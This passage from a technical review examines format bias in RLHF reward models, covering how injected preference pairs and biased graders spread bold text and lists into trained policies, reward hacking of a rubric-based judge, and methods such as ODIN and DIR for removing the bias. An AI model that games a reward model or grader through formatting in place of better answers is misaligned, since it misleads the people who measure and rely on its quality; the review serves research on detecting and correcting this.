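π*(a|x) = π₀(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/η) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the starting policy with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward. If bold adds g to the reward, and answers with and without it are otherwise equally good, then

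odds of bold after training = odds of bold before training × exp(g/η).

Raising the share of responses with bold from 0.37% to 26.9% multiplies the odds of bold by about 99. With η at 0.1, the value in the DPO runs, this requires a reward gap of 0.46, because exp(0.46/0.1) is about 99. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.46 means that the bold version is preferred 61% of the time.

An even smaller gap is enough in the iterative runs, because the researchers replaced the reference model, π₀, with the latest policy after each round, so the penalty counts only the distance moved in the current round. Over three rounds, the odds of bold grow by a factor of exp(3g/η). A gap of about 0.15, or a preference of about 54%, would raise the share of answers with bold from 0.37% to 1.7% after one round, 7.4% after two, and 27% after three.

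This calculation illustrates the mechanism, but the real runs differ from it. DPO used only the best and worst of five answers and ignored the size of the reward gap. After one round, the iterative policy was already about as biased as the offline one, which used bold in 4.2% of its answers, so the bias grew faster at first than the calculation predicts. PPO started with η at 0.01, where a reward gap of 0.46 would put bold in nearly every answer if training ran to the optimum. After one pass, bold appeared in 22.7% of answers, so either training stopped well short of the optimum or the bonus for bold was much smaller than 0.46.

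Zhang and colleagues attribute the stronger bias of iterative DPO and PPO to online learning, in which the policy keeps producing new answers for the reward model to score. This is plausible, because a policy that starts using bold more often gives later rounds more examples to reinforce. Offline DPO had few such examples if the starting model used bold as rarely on the training prompts as on AlpacaEval. In that case, only about 1,100 of the 300,000 answers available to it contained any. But the online methods were also freer to move away from the starting model, since iterative DPO reset the reference model twice and PPO's penalty for moving away was one-tenth as large. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of new answers from the effect of this extra freedom.

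### Would the bias have grown without the injected pairs?

A more serious gap is that the online experiments have no control run with an uninjected reward model. The RLHFlow model is the closest substitute because it shares the starting model, code and settings, although its reward model was trained on more preference data. It ended with bold in 41.5% of its answers, compared with 26.9% in the injected run. FsfairX, a reward model trained on RLHFlow's preference collection, scored the bold answer higher in 95.5% of matched pairs, so ordinary preference data could easily be responsible for the bolding. The injected pairs clearly changed the reward model, but it is unknown how much of the later growth in formatting they caused. All the trained policies were also 8-billion-parameter models, because the researchers lacked the resources for larger ones.

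Models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard offer evidence that the same process occurs when no one deliberately adds biased data. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues measured how often two chat models used each pattern before and after further preference training with SimPO or WPO, which are variants of DPO.

| Model | Bold (%) | List (%) | Exclamation mark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 86.88 | 79.38 | 50.00 |
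| with DPO | 94.29 | 83.98 | 40.12 |
| with SimPO | 90.93 | 76.27 | 31.43 |
| with WPO | 96.40 | 81.99 | 43.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-it | 53.63 | 67.50 | 48.13 |
| with SimPO | 64.25 | 75.50 | 25.13 |
| with WPO | 71.68 | 76.89 | 23.73 |

In all five tuned models, bold became more common and exclamation marks less common, so preference training doesn't add every kind of decoration. The SimPO version of Gemma was trained with ArmoRM as its reward model. In matched pairs, ArmoRM strongly favours bold, is neutral on lists and tends to score responses with exclamation marks lower. After training, the policy used more bold and far fewer exclamation marks, while its use of lists changed little. This is only one model, but the changes match ArmoRM's preferences, as one would expect if the bias had passed from the reward model to the policy.

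### When formatting goes with quality

Training can also make formatting more common when the reward model doesn't score it higher, if the policy's better answers happen to be formatted. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built an artificial case of this, using the word "AI" in place of a format pattern. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that kept mentioning "AI" or a poor, often harmful answer that did not.

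GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers. When two answers had similar content, it preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet in 41.21% of the resulting preference pairs only the winner contained the keyword, compared with 0.12% where only the loser did. A survey of human annotators found a similar imbalance. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels favoured the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of new pairs with similar content, and PPO raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19.4% to 100%.

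The team also replaced this reward model with four public ones that preferred answers without the keyword when the content was similar. Best-of-n sampling still made the keyword more common with all four, because the answers containing it were better. In a separate test with reward models trained on the policy's own answers, a slight quality advantage for answers with the keyword raised its rate from 11.0% to 33.2% at n = 16. When answers with and without the keyword were about equally good, the rate did not rise.

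This could also explain why bold increased under Zhang and colleagues' uninjected reward model. That model slightly favored bold, but Llama's answers with bold may also have been its better ones. A rise in formatting after training is therefore weak evidence of a biased reward model unless matched pairs show the bias separately.

Hahm and colleagues also tested the opposite case, in which the keyword had no link to quality, by training two small policies with the biased reward model. The keyword rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, so a biased reward model can spread a bias by itself, though the effect is much weaker. When they mixed biased pairs into ordinary preference data, the effect appeared at a share of 5%, far more than the 0.14% that shifted the list win rate. This is plausibly because quality could also explain the labels in their pairs, whereas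 only format could explain those in the injected list pairs. They leave open whether ordinary training creates such a strong link between a bias and quality.

### Formats that are hard to produce

How fast a policy exploits a bias also depends on whether it can produce the rewarded pattern. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on scores from a language-model judge that graded answers against written criteria. A second judge added 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as particular words, self-praise or a rigid three-part structure. They recorded the two scores separately, so they could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus.

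On an instruction-following dataset, the policy began to exploit the three-part structure at around step 301, compared with step 116 for the favoured words and step 478 for self-praise. Features that appeared more often in successful answers early in training spread sooner, which fits the findings of Hahm and colleagues. On a health dataset, the policy did not exploit the format bonus during the run.

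The structure also spread unusually slowly once exploitation had begun. Its share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the structure in 66% of attempts, compared with 95% to 100% for the other biases. They conclude that difficulty slowed the exploitation, though a comparison of four biases in one small model can't establish this firmly. Bold type and simple lists are much easier to produce, so the result gives little reason to expect them to spread as slowly.

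The format bonus also made the policy worse at following precise instructions, the task it was supposed to learn. Its score on IFBench, which tests this skill, fell from 31.7 before training to 27.3 after. The same training without the bonus raised the score to 33.3.

### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's entry in Chatbot Arena in spring 2025 is the best-known public case of a model tuned to please its graders, who were people. In its launch announcement, Meta advertised an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Elo is a rating calculated from wins and losses. On 8 April, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for public review. It also said, in a statement Willison reproduces, that it would add the public version and change its policies. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the released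 answers were longer and more heavily formatted.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge the entry was a chat-optimised version, one of several it was testing. The rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and the model's name included the word "Experimental". The adjustment in Arena's *Sentiment Control* lowered the ranks of the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 and raised that of the more restrained Claude 3.7. LMArena cautions that a positive tone may go with better answers, so the adjustment could also remove credit for real quality. These accounts show that Meta entered a specially tuned model whose heavily formatted answers did well with voters. They don't describe its training data or reward model, so the formatting could have come from a biased reward model or from a deliberate choice of style.

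## Methods for removing format bias and how they were tested

Developers can try to remove format bias from the preference data, from the reward model as it trains, or from its scores afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tried deleting formatted answers from the data. They also trained a reward model with separate outputs for quality and formatting, a design from earlier work on length bias.

### A reward model with two outputs

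Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, introduced the design. Lichang Chen was a lead author of both papers. An ordinary reward model ends in a single linear layer, called a head, which turns the network's representation of an answer into a score. ODIN has two heads that read the same representation. Call their outputs q(x, a), for quality, and f(x, a), for the unwanted feature. The sum of the two has to explain the preferences, so the ranking loss for a pair is

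−log σ([q(x, a⁺) + f(x, a⁺)] − [q(x, a⁻) + f(x, a⁻)]).

This loss doesn't determine how the heads divide the work, so a second loss is needed. Let c(a) be the amount of the feature in an answer, such as its number of tokens or bold words. Let ρ be the Pearson correlation across a batch of answers, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The correlation loss is

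C = |ρ(q, c)| − ρ(f, c).

C reaches its minimum of −1 when q has no correlation with the feature and f has a perfect one. Training adds λ·C for the winning answers and again for the losing ones, where λ sets the strength of the correction. After training, developers discard f and use only q.

In the example from the first section, a list adds 0.5 to an answer's reward, and a competing plain answer's better content adds 0.3. With perfect separation, the 0.5 ends up in f and the 0.3 in q. The sum still gives the list a 55% chance of winning, but q alone gives the plain answer a 57% chance.

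ODIN also pushes the two heads' weights to be orthogonal and normalises them, so that training can't reduce the losses by shrinking the quality head to zero. Zhang and colleagues mention neither step.

On human-labelled conversations, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.422 to 0.008, and accuracy on held-out pairs only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the corrected model was still right on 82.4% of pairs in which the better answer was longer and only 45.4% of those in which it was shorter, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for the ordinary model. This gap may remain despite the near-zero correlation because the correlation covers answers to many different prompts, whereas each pair compares two answers to the same prompt.

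Chen and colleagues then trained policies with the quality head. GPT-4 rated these policies higher than policies trained with an ordinary reward model when both gave answers of similar length, averaging 210 tokens or more. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites two less favourable results from other groups. One group found no advantage over an ordinary reward model, but compared the policies at the same training step instead of the same length. In the other group's test, ODIN's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 12.19%, against 18.97% for the ordinary policy. ODIN's win rate was also below the starting model's 16.97%, so the re-implementation may have failed.

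### Adapting the method to rare patterns

For format bias, Zhang and colleagues let c be the number of bold words or list items. They write that they evaluated the model using only the format head. They almost certainly meant the quality head, because the loss trains the format head to give higher scores to answers with more formatting, yet the reported win rates are close to 50%.

Unlike length, bold is absent from most answers. In a batch with no bold, c is zero for every answer, so its standard deviation is also zero and the Pearson correlation, which divides by it, is undefined. If 2.5% of answers contain bold, about 82% of batches of eight will have none, compared with about 4% of batches of 128, the size used in the paper. The paper doesn't specify whether the correlation is computed over the whole batch or only the part on each processor, so it is unclear how often it was undefined.

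A batch of n answers with only one bold answer creates a different problem. The correlation is then

ρ(q, c) = (q₁ − q̄) / (s · √(n − 1)),

where q₁ is the bold answer's quality score, and q̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the batch. The only way to make this zero is to give the bold answer an average score, however good or bad it is. The correction can therefore erase information about quality.

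Zhang and colleagues' solution, which they call reordering, puts pairs that contain the format pattern in separate batches from those that don't. They apply the correlation loss only to batches with the pattern. These batches contain many formatted answers, so any single answer has less influence on the loss.

### Results on reward models

The table gives win rates on matched pairs and accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench, all in per cent. The researchers trained every model except the one in the last row on unfiltered UltraFeedback data.

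| Treatment | λ | Bold win rate | List win rate | Reasoning | Safety | Chat | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.0 | 92.5 | 85.1 | 83.1 | 98.3 | 71.4 |
| Bold | 0.1 | 56.0 | – | 81.0 | 75.8 | 84.2 | 63.3 |
| Bold, reordered | 0.1 | 54.5 | – | 88.6 | 83.3 | 98.0 | 72.5 |
| List | 0.1 | – | 57.0 | 88.9 | 82.9 | 98.4 | 71.6 |
| List, reordered | 0.1 | – | 54.0 | 89.4 | 83.6 | 98.4 | 72.9 |
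| Both, reordered | 0.2 | 50.5 | 53.0 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 97.2 | 72.8 |
| Formatted answers deleted | – | 49.0 | 52.5 | 81.4 | 75.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 |

The correction for bold lowered the score on ordinary chat by 14 points without reordering, but barely lowered it with reordering. Lists are about 11 times as common as bold in UltraFeedback (the paper's text puts the ratio at about 20), and reordering made less difference for them. This supports the idea that the drop came from having too few examples of bold in each batch.

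The method removed most of the average preference for bold and lists. But before measuring accuracy, Zhang and colleagues excluded the RewardBench pairs in which only one answer had bold or a list. The accuracy figures therefore show how much the correction reduces accuracy on the remaining pairs, not whether it helps the model choose a better plain answer over a formatted one. The matched pairs can't show this either, because both answers in each pair have the same content. The hard split of RM-Bench tests this kind of choice, but the paper doesn't use it.

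Removing the correlation between reward and format is also different from removing the bonus for format. Suppose that answers with bold have better content, worth 0.2 on average. For its scores to be uncorrelated with bold, the quality head must subtract 0.2 for the bold itself, so it would score the plain version of a matched pair higher. The two-head models show no sign of such a penalty, with win rates between 50.5% and 57.0%.

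### The case against deletion

Deleting every pair with bold or a list in either answer removed the bias about as well as the two-head model did. The differences between their win rates could easily be due to chance. But the deletion method discarded 57% of the data, and accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points in every category.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that filtering is not enough. Their experiment doesn't include a model trained on a random 43% of the pairs, so the loss could come from having less data or from losing prompts that call for lists. Most of the deletions must be due to lists, because deleting only the pairs with bold would remove about 6% of the data if bold occurs independently in the two answers. Deletion might work well for rare patterns, but the paper doesn't test this.

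"From Lists to Emojis" also cites the slight preference for bold that remained after filtering in the injection experiment. This is weak evidence that a bias survives filtering, because the deletion model in the table shows no such preference. The loss of accuracy is a stronger argument against deletion.

### Re-ranking eight models

Zhang and colleagues also used an ordinary and a debiased reward model to rank eight models on the AlpacaEval prompts.

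| Model | Ordinary rank | Debiased rank |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 2 |
| OpenPipe's GPT-4 Turbo mixture | 7 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B with WPO | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 8 |

After the correction, all four Llama models fell in the ranking and the other four rose. This would be expected if formatting had inflated the Llama models' scores, but the reward models were also built on Llama. The authors suggest that a preference for its own family explains why the debiased model still placed an 8-billion-parameter Llama above GPT-4. The correction may have weakened a preference for other Llama habits as well as for formatting, and the two effects can't be distinguished from the ranking. The ratings were Elo scores, which can move by up to 32 points after one comparison, so models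 of similar strength could also have swapped places by chance.

The paper describes this experiment as evaluating policies with the debiased reward model. No policy was trained with that model, so the paper does not show whether the correction would have prevented the increase in bold text and lists described in the previous section.

### Later methods

Pearson correlation measures only straight-line relationships. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to answers with one bold phrase and 0 to answers with none or two. If the three kinds of answer are equally common, the correlation is zero, even though the number of bold phrases determines the score. Mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are independent, is 0.64 nats in this case.

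Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, penalise an estimate of mutual information instead. In their method, DIR, a small classifier reads the difference between the reward model's representations, h, of two answers and predicts a label b, such as which answer is longer. For a batch of B pairs, the penalty is

(1/B) Σᵢ [log P(bᵢ | hᵢ) − (1/B) Σⱼ log P(bⱼ | hᵢ)].

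The penalty is large when the classifier assigns the correct label a much higher probability than labels from other pairs, and about zero when the representation contains no information about the feature. The classifier keeps training alongside the reward model. The paper's formula has a minus sign before the penalty, which would make training strengthen the link between the representation and the feature, so the released code is worth checking before reproducing the method.

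In the format test, DIR's win rates were 51.2% for bold and 52.0% for lists. Its accuracy on the filtered RewardBench was 80.1% on difficult chat, 89.6% on safety and 92.2% on reasoning, all higher than the two-head model's, but only 93.0% on ordinary chat. The figures for the ordinary, deletion and two-head models match Zhang and colleagues' table to the decimal, so Li and colleagues probably copied them instead of replicating the results. DIR was built on Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3, and its training data included injected biased pairs. The newer base model could account for some of the improvement.

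Li and colleagues tested the format correction only on reward models, but they did train policies with DIR's correction for length. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, one of these policies beat the baseline in 54.3% of comparisons and shortened the average answer from 754 to 679 tokens. However, the correlation between the reward model's scores and answer length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. Adding a correction for sycophancy, or flattering agreement with the user, made the correction for length slightly weaker.

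Other methods leave the reward model's loss unchanged. Liu and colleagues' RRM adds training pairs with permuted prompts so that the reward model relies less on features unrelated to the prompt. According to Lamparth and colleagues, DPO with RRM's rewards raised a policy's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 33.46% to 52.49% and made its answers shorter. The NTT method by Shinoda and colleagues avoids retraining by resetting fewer than 2% of a trained reward model's neurons when the model scores an answer, but its results were mixed.

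### Removing a bias or moving it elsewhere

A policy that no longer earns a bonus for bold text may start using more emojis. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. To detect it, they compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward, and check whether real quality improved and whether other unwanted features changed.

| Real quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Other unwanted features changed |
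|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No practical effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

Their main theorem concerns scores computed on a fixed set of answers, such as RewardBench accuracy or matched-pair win rates. They construct four cases in which every such score is identical but the correction has a different outcome: success, contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer.

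The four cases differ only in the starting policy. To see why this matters, suppose bold and emojis each add 0.2 to the reward and η is 0.1, so that each bonus multiplies an answer's relative weight by exp(2), or about 7.4. The starting policy uses emojis in a third of its answers. If it uses bold independently of emojis, training raises that share to 79%, whether or not bold earns a bonus.

Now suppose a third of its answers contain only bold, a third only emojis, and a third neither. With both bonuses, training puts emojis in 47% of answers. Without the bonus for bold, it puts them in 79%. The corrected reward model is the same in both cases, so testing it on a fixed set of answers can't reveal the difference.

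The theorem proves that substitution can go undetected, but not that it is common. To show that it can happen in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a length penalty at three strengths, with four runs at each. At the strongest setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct.

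Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused both changes. Whether greater confidence caused the loss of accuracy is less clear, since shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact. Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite side effects. Their policy trained with a length penalty scored 7 points below the baseline on MMLU and 15 points above it on TriviaQA. The side effects of a correction evidently depend on the setup, and testing on a single benchmark can miss them.

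Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. When all the AlpacaEval answers were pooled, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the new bias was stronger than the original. The correlation loss in the two-head method also mixes answers to different prompts, so it could hide the same problem. Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs reduce this risk somewhat, because each pair contains two versions of an answer to the same prompt.

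Something similar may have happened with OffsetBias, which favoured bold text less than the model it was built from but favoured lists more. However, this comparison used reward scores, not the behaviour of a trained policy, and OffsetBias was not designed to correct format bias.

### What a stronger test would involve

None of the 30 works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough evidence to establish success as the survey defines it. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting. Twelve, including ODIN, reported better policies but did not measure enough other features. The remaining 13, including DIR, did not isolate the correction's effect on policy quality. The survey doesn't include Zhang and colleagues, but their method would belong in this last group because Zhang and colleagues never trained a policy with it.

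Lamparth and colleagues recommend using both the original and the corrected reward model to select answers by best-of-n sampling or to train a policy briefly, then measuring real quality and other features, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend repeating the test with at least two unrelated starting policies, since the choice of starting policy can affect the outcome.

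Papers that test a correction should also report the reward scale before and after it. Halving every reward leaves RewardBench accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty. A policy might then use less bold text only because it has moved less from its starting point.

A second theorem shows that these measurements are enough to distinguish the outcomes. It follows almost directly from the definitions, and it assumes that researchers can measure real quality, which is difficult. The test detects substitution only among the features that researchers track. For format bias, those should include emojis, exclamation marks, links, headers and tables. Zhang and colleagues had matched pairs for the first three, but they report the debiased models' win rates only for bold and lists.
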